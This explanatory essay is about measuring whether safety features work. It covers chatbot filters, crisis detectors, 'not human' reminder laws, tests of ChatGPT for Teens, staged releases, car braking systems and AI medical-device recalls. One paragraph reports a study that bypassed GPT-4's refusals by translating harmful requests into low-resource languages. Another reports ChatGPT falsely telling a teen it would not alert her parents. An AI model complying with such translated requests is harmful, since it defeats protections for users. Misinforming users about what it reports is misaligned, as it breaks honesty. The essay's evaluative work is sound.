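The filters' confidence was unreliable too. Companies often let a filter decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a human reviewer. This works only if the filter is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Every public filter that Pham and colleagues tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy on at least one unfamiliar format. Such a filter might be 90 percent confident on average and right less than 60 percent of the time. A developer who tested only one format would not know about this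 weakness. It is not inevitable, since the researchers greatly improved a small filter by training it on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats.

Errors can also affect some groups of users more than others. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that software trained to detect offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. Safety features can also miss more harmful requests in some languages than in others. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79 percent of the requests, compared with about 1 percent in English. Both studies tested older systems, and current ones may do better or worse.

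An overall average can hide such differences. If a dialect accounts for 5 percent of harmless messages, and a filter wrongly blocks 10 percent of those but only 1 percent of the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is 1.45 percent. Developers can find the problem by measuring the rate separately for each dialect and language, which requires enough harmless examples in each.

### When most alerts are wrong

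Suppose a company wants to detect chatbot users who are in a suicidal crisis, and that this applies to one conversation in a thousand. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95 percent, which means that it flags 95 percent of the conversations with a crisis. Its specificity is 99 percent, which means that it correctly ignores 99 percent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

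| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| No alert | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts, or about 9 percent, are right. The detector is wrong about just 1 percent of the people who are not in crisis, but they outnumber the people in crisis 999 to 1. The same effect occurred with the sepsis model, which gave false alarms to a smaller share of patients at MetroHealth than in Oregon. A smaller share of its alerts at MetroHealth were right, because sepsis was much rarer there.

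A benchmark can hide this problem. If half of the test conversations involved a crisis, 99 percent of the same detector's alerts would be right. The benchmark may also be too small to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. By the rule of three, a detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the rate that produces the 9,990 false alerts in the table.

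Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If the chatbot shows a link to a helpline, most people who don't need it can ignore it, and 950 people in crisis see a number they can call. A few users may find the link hurtful or stop confiding in the chatbot, so the company should check the link's effect. But the link could be worthwhile even if only a small share of the people in crisis used it.

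Sending the police is much harder to justify. There would be about 10.5 mistaken visits for each correct one, so the average benefit of a correct visit would have to be more than 10.5 times the average harm of a mistaken one. If a correct visit saved a life in 1 case out of 100 and a mistaken visit led to a death in 1 case out of 1,000, the police would save 9 or 10 people and cause the deaths of about 10 others who had been in no danger. Nobody knows the true figures, but mistaken visits can be dangerous, as when police drew their guns on Taki Allen because a bag of Doritos had been mistaken for a gun.

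The company could ask a person to read each flagged conversation before anyone calls the police. If the reviewer dismissed 95 percent of the false alerts and wrongly dismissed 10 percent of the true ones, police would make 855 correct visits and about 500 mistaken ones. That is a great improvement, but 145 people in crisis would now get no visit, and the reviewer would have read nearly 10,000 private conversations with people who were not in crisis. The company could also have the reviewer write to the user before deciding whether to call the police, and still show the helpline link to everyone the detector flags.

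## Chatbot safety features studied after launch

Lawmakers and chatbot companies often introduce safety features before anyone has measured how the features affect users. New York and California ordered companies to remind people that a chatbot is not human, although researchers had not shown that such reminders help. OpenAI launched protections for teenagers in August 2026, and outside testers could examine them only after launch.

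### What the reminder laws require

New York's rule covers AI companions, chatbots that people talk to for company or emotional support. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to give users a "clear and conspicuous notification" that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice at the beginning of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day. They must also repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

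California's law, SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, treats adults and minors differently. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a company has to tell an adult that a companion chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the user is talking to an AI and, at least every three hours, remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), would have required reminders every three hours for everyone. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California also limited minors' chatbot sessions in September 2026.

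The reminders are also meant for people who know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores explains that these people start to treat it as human anyway, and he thinks a reminder interrupts their growing emotional attachment. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the rule under "Interrupt extended use" and gives its starting date as November 5, 2025.

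### Why a reminder might do harm

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised these laws in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee, they argue that people with chatbot companions already know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. A reminder that it isn't human might even strengthen the attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell the whole school, so the reminder would repeat their reason for confiding, and confiding in someone makes people feel closer to them.

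A reminder could also make a lonely user feel lonelier. The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a user might attempt suicide in the hope of joining the chatbot in its own reality. They think the danger depends on the conversation, so a reminder that does no harm during a chat about films might hurt someone who has just written that they have no friends. They want research on when to send or pause reminders.

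Some of this argument is based on studies, several of which have found that users know their companion is not human. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which emotional conversations made people more attached to a chatbot. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad" about venting to an AI because it seemed to mean having nobody else.

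The reminder's effects are inferred. That participant was sad without a reminder, which shows that the knowledge can hurt but not that repeating it hurts more. The fear about suicide draws on a young person's final message about wanting to join a chatbot. The message is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that a reminder has ever caused a death.

### The case for reminding people more often

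Others want more reminders. The American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to build in regular ones, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026). An essay in Undark calls for chatbots to remind users frequently during a conversation, rather than once, that they are talking to an AI system with clear limits.

Serena Oduro of Data & Society, an American research institute, takes a position between the two. Her colleagues interviewed people who use chatbots for emotional support and found that they knew they were talking to a chatbot. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) therefore doubts that telling users a chatbot isn't human is the best way to protect them. She would still require regular notices, but they would cover the chatbot's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs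 of dependence. She wants them to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges, which is when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo most fear that a reminder could do harm.

A supporter of reminders can also reply that people can know something without keeping it in mind. Drivers know that speeding is dangerous and still slow down when a sign shows their speed. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed 183 people for three weeks and found that those who saw their chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. If reminders made a chatbot seem less human, they might reduce those effects. But the study did not test reminders, and people who see a chatbot as human may differ from others in many ways.

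*Disclosure By Design* (2026) recommends that a chatbot always state that it is an AI when a user asks directly. This avoids interrupting the user, but it doesn't help people who never think to ask.

### What experiments on labels have found

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a label changes how people respond to a chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, whether they felt understood and cared for, or whether they planned to make up with the other person.

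In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to see no label, a prominent AI label, or the same label with the instructions the chatbot was following. The chatbot then tried to persuade them to support a policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with the AI label. The AI label changed how warmly people felt towards the chatbot by less than 5.2 points out of 100, if at all. In every group, including the one without a label, between 98 and 99 percent of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

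The third group's support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants had learned that the chatbot was instructed to persuade them and to hide this. A label can evidently change people's reactions if it contains information that is new to them.

New information doesn't always help, though. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were no more willing to apologise and remained about as sure they were in the right. The researchers warn that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

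These results are evidence that a simple reminder won't keep people from getting attached. They are weaker evidence that the reminder is harmless, because each participant had one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and neither paper reports effects on loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Someone who has confided in the same companion chatbot every night for a year might react very differently, and detecting harm to a small share of such users would take a much larger study.

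The notice at the beginning of a conversation is easier to defend than the one every three hours. It is brief and could help the occasional person who is mistaken. The later reminder reaches only people who have been talking for hours, who are probably lonelier and more attached than the average user.

A company could test the later reminder without breaking either law. New York sets only a minimum frequency, so a company could randomly assign some adults to get a reminder every hour and others every three hours. In California, it could compare reminders with no reminders, at least among adults whom the chatbot does not mislead. The test would need an independent safety board with the power to stop it if users got worse.

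Changing how the chatbot behaves may be more useful than labelling it. In the experiment on emotional conversations, the researchers also varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. The versions that sought one increased users' attachment on every measure.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after launch

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, instructions and menu options that ChatGPT switches on when an account appears to belong to someone aged 13 to 17. OpenAI said ChatGPT should not encourage these users to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can also receive alerts in certain high-risk situations.

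The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the campaign group Common Sense Media, happened to have tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in the five weeks before the launch. Its testers then repeated the same prompts between August 25 and September 28. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period. They included 390 about mental health, and three child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of these called for a crisis referral. The institute counted a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical resource as a referral. These were the results for the 201 prompts on 13-year-olds' accounts:

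| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute concluded that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, and rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. But the referral rate was 77 percent before the launch and 74 percent after it, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be due to chance. Only 6 percent of all replies failed to tell the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, so at least three-quarters of the replies that missed a referral still gave that advice.

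The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, and it varied greatly by topic.

| Topic | Replies naming a hotline, before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

After the launch, ChatGPT was much less likely to show a hotline to a depressed teenager and much more likely to show one to a teenager with a drug problem. The share of its replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question, often about whether the user was in physical danger, fell from virtually all to 13 percent. When a tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering, ChatGPT did not ask where the friend was.

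Other results were better. ChatGPT consistently refused sexual role-play in both periods. The institute's clinicians thought much of its advice after the launch was sound, and in some areas better than before. For instance, it refused to give a 13-year-old with signs of an eating disorder a minimum number of calories, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor.

This was a before-and-after study, so it has the same weakness as the hospital studies of kidney alerts. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that it can't separate such a change from the effect of the teen mode. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because if adults had also stopped seeing hotlines, the teen mode would probably not have been the cause. The institute also did not measure how often its reviewers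 agreed.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Its verdict was still about as harsh as possible, though the funding might have made it more lenient towards OpenAI. Common Sense Media let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave the company no say over the conclusions.

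OpenAI replied that its own, larger data show an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be true. ChatGPT might display more hotlines because more teenagers were using it, or because it was offering help to people who didn't need it. The institute found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for one. Parents would learn more from the share of teenagers in a real crisis who saw a hotline.

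### The missing alerts

The institute tested parental alerts separately. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four girls in crisis. One asked for a plan to end her life, one asked how to cut herself more deeply, and two described eating disorders. The conversations lasted from less than five minutes to an hour, and no parent's account received an alert.

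Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, 541 crisis prompts on one account led to two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, 251 crisis prompts on another account also led to two alerts, each within an hour. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious the teenager's messages are.

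Another explanation, according to OpenAI, is that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute found that some but not all of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, and it did not say how many. If six accounts had finished linking and none sent an alert, the testers could say with 95 percent confidence that alerts fail in at least 60 percent of such conversations, but if only one had, they could conclude very little.

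Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a weakness, because a parent may link the accounts on the same evening that a child seems desperate. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the institute's draft. Until then, parents had no obvious way to know that the alerts were not yet working.

### Harms that test prompts cannot reveal

Testers can count missing alerts, but not how many parents were relying on them. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media predicts that parents will conclude from OpenAI's announcement that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like a friend, and will teach rather than do the homework. Some parents probably did get a false impression, since OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but did not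 switch them on until September 10. Parents can also set hours during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor rather than give answers, but a teenager can get around this by deleting one word from the message box. OpenAI told Axios that this flexibility was deliberate, but it may still surprise parents who thought their child couldn't bypass the setting.

Nobody in this dispute has measured whether parents supervise their children less as a result. The effect may be small, because the institute itself wrote in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* that most families don't understand or adopt parental controls. Parents who have never linked an account can't be relying on its alerts, though the name "ChatGPT for Teens" might still reassure them. OpenAI could find out by asking parents, before and after they link an account, how often they talk to their child about problems.

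An alert that works could also endanger a teenager. One of the girls the testers played was Amara, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, who told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure in her case too, though the lack of an alert might have protected a real girl in her position. Because Amara was fictional, the test could not measure the danger an alert could pose.

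Suppose OpenAI sends 1,000 alerts about teenagers who really are in danger, and 50 of them go to an abusive parent. If the alerts prevent a suicide attempt in 2 percent of the other 950 homes but provoke one in 20 percent of the abusive homes, they prevent 19 attempts and cause 10. These percentages are invented, but they show how alerts could prevent more suicide attempts than they cause and still be very dangerous for teenagers with abusive parents.

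Teenagers have some protection because they can refuse to link their account or unlink it at any time, but an abusive parent can insist that they keep it linked. Teenagers may also not realise what ChatGPT will pass on. In one test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although the account had alerts switched on. OpenAI could reduce the danger by letting teenagers choose another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive the alerts instead.

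### Guessing a user's age

Teenagers who register as adults get none of these protections unless ChatGPT detects their age. OpenAI estimates age with software that considers, among other things, what people talk about and when they are online. The institute tested this software on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers said they were 13 and sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as middle-school homework and locker combinations. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never switched on the teen mode. A parent who saw those replies might reasonably think the teen mode was on.

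OpenAI says it deliberately waits for several signals before predicting a user's age, which can take up to two weeks, and gives users some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that age prediction fails, but it does show that a 13-year-old could use an adult account for a week without the full protections, even after stating their age.

OpenAI has a reason to be slow in guessing a user's age, since faster guesses would put more adults in the teen mode by mistake. The institute did not test how often this happens. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so an error rate of even 1 percent among adults would affect millions of people. Adults placed in the teen mode by mistake can leave it by proving their age to an outside company that checks identity. For most this would be a nuisance, but some have no suitable documents, and others may not want to prove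 their identity to keep discussing a private problem.

The institute would treat everyone as a minor until they prove otherwise. That would protect almost all of the teenagers who lie about their age, but every adult would have to show proof or accept the restrictions. The more good the teen mode does, the more adults it is worth inconveniencing, but its benefit is unclear from the hotline figures.

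### Releasing protections now or proving them first

The best argument for releasing imperfect protections is that teenagers already use chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a Virginia legislative commission, cites a survey in which 64 percent of American teenagers said they used them. The commission points to social media, where companies' voluntary promises achieved little and lawmakers who waited for scientific proof acted too late. It recommends passing laws against the most extreme harms now and requiring companies to publish the data that researchers need to improve those laws.

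The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent testers have confirmed that the protections work. This would be safest if teenagers stayed away, but many would probably register as adults. The institute's own test suggests that ChatGPT would take at least a week to identify them as teenagers. Until then, they would be using a version without the teen mode's parental alerts and restrictions.

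Testing a new feature before adding it also doesn't require keeping teenagers off ChatGPT. If OpenAI had delayed the teen mode, they would have kept using the ordinary version, which in July was naming a hotline in 63 percent of its replies about depression. With its resources, OpenAI could probably have run the 201 crisis prompts in a few days. It would have seen the fall to 3 percent before any teenager was affected, and could have corrected it while releasing the parts that worked. The danger teenagers already face is a good reason not to wait years for a trial of every filter, but it doesn't justify skipping a test that takes days.

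Parental alerts and reminders need more than prompt tests, because whether they help depends on how a parent or a lonely user reacts. Even cheap, well-meant support can do harm, as online skills training for suicidal patients may have done. Delaying the three-hourly reminder would probably have done little harm, since there is no good evidence that it protects anyone. A long delay is harder to justify for alerts, because if they work, people could die without them. But before launching alerts, OpenAI could at least have asked teenagers from abusive homes, and the people who run helplines for them, what would happen when a parent received one.

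## Staged release and monitoring in use

The main alternative to a long trial before launch is a staged release, in which a company releases a feature to a few people first to see how they react, and to more only if the results are good. The first users get any benefit immediately, and a harmful feature reaches only a fraction of the people it might have hurt.

### Planning the stages

Suppose a carmaker has new emergency-braking software for a million cars. The company doesn't know that the software will brake without cause and injure someone in 1 in 10,000 cars within a month of installation. It installs the software in 1,000 cars, waits a month, adds 10,000 more, waits again, and then adds 100,000.

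| Cars added | Highest risk consistent with no injuries (95% confidence) | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

If the carmaker stops after the third stage, the software will have injured about 11 people instead of 100. This fault would probably not show up in the first stage, but one that injured 1 driver in 100 almost certainly would, and stopping there would limit the injuries to about 10 instead of 10,000.

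The table applies only if an investigator can tell when the software caused an injury. If the extra crashes look like any others, the carmaker needs a comparison group. This is easy to arrange in a staged release, because most owners have to wait anyway and the company can choose at random who gets the software first. But the comparison requires many more cars. If 1 percent of drivers normally have an injury crash in a year and the software raises this to 1.1 percent, the carmaker would have to follow about 163,000 cars with the software and 163,000 without it for a full year.

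The carmaker should choose its measures of harm before the first stage. Otherwise it may report whichever of twenty measures looks best, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. The measures should also cover harms the feature might cause. A carmaker that counted only collisions with the car in front would overlook drivers who braked for nothing and were hit from behind.

A stopping rule states in advance which results will halt the release. Without one, people who have spent years on a feature can always find a reason to wait for another month of data. But checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. With five tests at the usual 5 percent level, a feature with no effect has about a 14 percent chance of showing a "significant" effect at least once. Statisticians therefore ask for stronger evidence at each check. A company can still reasonably accept more false alarms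 when deciding whether to pause than when making a final decision, as long as the pause is short.

Finally, somebody must be able to withdraw the feature. In October 2021, Tesla sent an update of its experimental driver-assistance software to a test group of nearly 12,000 cars, and a communication fault made some of them brake or warn of collisions for no reason. Drivers began complaining within a day, and within hours of the complaints Tesla cancelled the update and switched off automatic braking in the affected cars until it had a fix. It knew of no crashes or injuries. However, Tesla had favoured owners with high scores for careful driving when it chose the test group, and they may cope better than most drivers when a car brakes suddenly.

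A company may not be the best judge of when to stop a release. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision was a safety feature, meant to keep a stopped car from causing another crash. California regulators suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and said one reason was that the company had not initially shown them video of the dragging. Cruise then corrected the software in its 950 cars.

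### Anti-lock brakes

Carmakers sometimes create a comparison group by accident because they add a feature to one model at a time, as they did with anti-lock brakes. When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels lock, and the car skids and stops responding to steering. Anti-lock brakes sense that a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second.

Anti-lock brakes had excellent results in track tests. Kahane and Dang (2009) report in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* that NHTSA's expert drivers made 494 emergency stops in a straight line with the system switched on, and no vehicle turned sideways. With the system off, vehicles turned sideways on every surface, including in 72 of 88 stops on an especially slippery one. Anti-lock brakes shortened stopping distances by 5 percent on dry concrete and 14 percent on ordinary wet roads, but lengthened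 them by 28 percent on gravel. In 1991, Congress told NHTSA to consider new brake standards, including a requirement for anti-lock brakes.

Crash data were much less encouraging. NHTSA compared fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 in the last two model years without the brakes and the first two with them. Cars without them had 431 fatal crashes in which they rolled over or hit a fixed object, and cars with them had 463. To allow for the number of cars on the road, the agency divided these figures by collisions between vehicles on dry roads, which the brakes seemed hardly to affect:

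change in risk = (463 ÷ 858) ÷ (431 ÷ 1,021) − 1 = 0.28

Fatal crashes off the road were 28 percent more common with anti-lock brakes. Fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads were 24 percent less common, and those with pedestrians also fell, so the total number of fatal crashes hardly changed. In 1996, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration indefinitely postponed any requirement for anti-lock brakes.

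One possible explanation was risk compensation. The best-known evidence for it comes from Munich, where the psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a taxi fleet for three years. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes but were otherwise almost identical to the rest. The fleet had 747 accidents, and the taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate. Observers posing as passengers, who didn't know which brakes a taxi had, noted that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

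This is good evidence that some drivers take more risks with better brakes, but weaker evidence that the extra risk cancels out the whole benefit. If the accidents were split about evenly between the two groups, a difference of less than roughly 15 percent could easily be due to chance. Taxi drivers also know their brakes unusually well and can earn more by driving faster.

NHTSA looked for the same behaviour in the United States by putting ordinary drivers in a simulator, tracking others on the road, and reviewing individual crashes. It found little evidence that anti-lock brakes made people drive more aggressively. Risk compensation also doesn't explain the crash pattern very well, because more reckless drivers should have hit other cars more often, but drivers with anti-lock brakes hit them less often.

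Ignorance probably explains part of the increase. Many drivers pumped the pedal, as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes, or let go when it vibrated. Others may have steered too abruptly in a panic. With locked wheels the car would have gone straight on, but with anti-lock brakes it could follow the steering wheel off the road. From 1995, NHTSA and the industry taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". Kahane and Dang then analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007. These are their estimates for passenger cars:

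| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes, all roads | Wet, snowy or icy roads |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% | +1% |
| Fatal, car runs off the road | +9% | +34% |
| Fatal, car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | None |
| Fatal, driver at fault in a collision with another vehicle | −4% | −12% |
| All crashes, fatal or not | −6% | −16% |

The 90 percent confidence interval for the effect of anti-lock brakes on all fatal crashes runs from a 4 percent decrease to a 2 percent increase. The brakes clearly prevented many minor crashes, but Kahane and Dang still had no convincing explanation for the additional fatal crashes off the road.

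The total also does not show a shift in who died. Farmer, Lund and colleagues found in *Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems* that vehicles with antilock brakes had more crashes that killed their own occupants and somewhat fewer that killed other people. A car buyer might object to that shift even if the total number of deaths stayed the same.

Withdrawing anti-lock brakes in 1994 would probably have been a mistake, because electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car on course, uses the same hardware. NHTSA estimated in 2007 that stability control cut fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by 36 percent, far more than enough to offset the increase in these crashes from anti-lock brakes. The crash data available in 1994 could not have shown this benefit.

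### Emergency braking on the road

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle in front 49 percent less often than those without it. For crashes with at least a moderate injury, the reduction was 55 percent. The overall reduction rose from 44 percent with older systems to 53 percent with newer ones. RAND's forecast for driverless cars assumed a similar improvement after release, but wider use may not have caused the improvement in emergency braking.

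The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5 percent. Systems that merely warned drivers they were leaving their lane did not significantly reduce crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. The researchers knew which features each vehicle had but not whether the driver had switched them off, so a feature may work better when it is on than these figures suggest.

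The 49 percent figure leaves out crashes in which a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. Regulators learn about these crashes mainly from complaints. In March 2024, NHTSA began investigating Honda Insights and Passports after drivers reported sudden braking with nothing in the way. When it widened the investigation to about 295,000 cars in January 2025, it had 475 reports, including three alleged crashes with eight injuries and no deaths. By December 2025, the agency had not listed a recall, according to *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*.

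Complaints alone can't show whether the feature does more harm than good, because that also depends on how many crashes it prevents. Waymo cites a national count of about 10.5 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2022, out of some 280 million on the road. At that rate, 295,000 cars would be in about 11,000 crashes a year. If one in ten of these involved hitting the vehicle in front, and the feature halved that number, it would prevent about 550 crashes a year. Even if drivers reported only one in a hundred of the crashes caused by needless braking, the feature would still prevent more crashes than it caused. The investigation is still worthwhile, because Honda may be able to correct the fault without losing the benefit.

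### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo has gradually expanded its driverless taxi service to five metropolitan areas. The company compares its taxis' crashes over 271 million miles with those of human drivers in the same counties, using police reports and official estimates of the distance driven. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most and leaves out freeways.

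| Crashes with any injury | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| At intersections, with another vehicle | 15 | 404 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 88 | 169 |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 |

Waymo counts every crash regardless of who was at fault. About half of its injury crashes involve one vehicle hitting another from behind, the crash type where its advantage is smallest. The table doesn't show how often the taxi was in front, or whether it had braked unexpectedly.

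The comparison depends partly on Waymo's assumption that police miss 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo raises the human figure to account for them. Without this adjustment, its taxis would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of the reported 82 percent. The comparison also covers only the cities where the taxis operate. None of these cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

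Waymo's figures work out to about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the taxis' true rate could be nearly three times as high, but it would still be about 85 percent lower than the human rate. Both figures may be too low, because Waymo classifies its own crashes as "unknown" when it can't get the police report and doesn't adjust the human figure for serious crashes that police never recorded.

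Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare its death rate meaningfully with that of human drivers, so it doesn't report deaths separately. But it has already published the human death rates it will compare against, which makes it harder to choose a flattering benchmark later.

All these figures combine many versions of the software, so the good record of older versions could hide a new fault for months. A monitoring plan should therefore also count crashes separately after each major update, even though the smaller numbers make the result less certain.

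### Recalls of AI medical devices

Monitoring can also help show whether testing before release makes a difference. Many AI devices in American hospitals reached the market without a reported clinical study, so researchers can compare their recalls with those of devices that had one.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for other devices cleared in the same way. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty.

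Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar difference among 903 devices before adjusting for anything:

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of the gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9 percent if it did not. Devices with no information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52. They still count missing information as a risk factor, because they required only an 80 percent probability that it was associated with more recalls.

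Hardware may explain much of the difference. Companies recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 percent of those that were purely software. A scanner can overheat or break however well its maker has tested the AI, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. But Ren and colleagues could have missed a real effect, because their method is designed to shrink weak associations towards zero and their data included only 43 recalled devices.

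Missing validation therefore seems to predict recall, but neither study shows that a clinical trial would have prevented a recall. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a company that looks hard for faults will find more of them. Direct evidence about patients is scarce. A 2026 paper is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### Where monitoring fails

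Monitoring only helps if someone records the harm. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the FDA's database of harm reports and found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. Two reports concerned a hospital monitoring system that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Because the database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell from two reports whether such failures are rare.

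Some failures are never reported. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The software is badly wrong, but no single case proves it, because an 80 percent chance allows for some healthy patients. Somebody has to collect all 100 results to see the error. Doctors may also ignore software they find useless, without telling the manufacturer.

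A harm is also easy to miss when it looks like the danger the feature is supposed to prevent. A car that leaves a wet road because of its anti-lock brakes looks much like one that skidded off without them, so researchers could see the increase in these crashes only in the totals. They could calculate those totals because the United States has recorded every fatal crash since 1975, but nobody keeps a similar record of chatbot users who become lonelier after a reminder.

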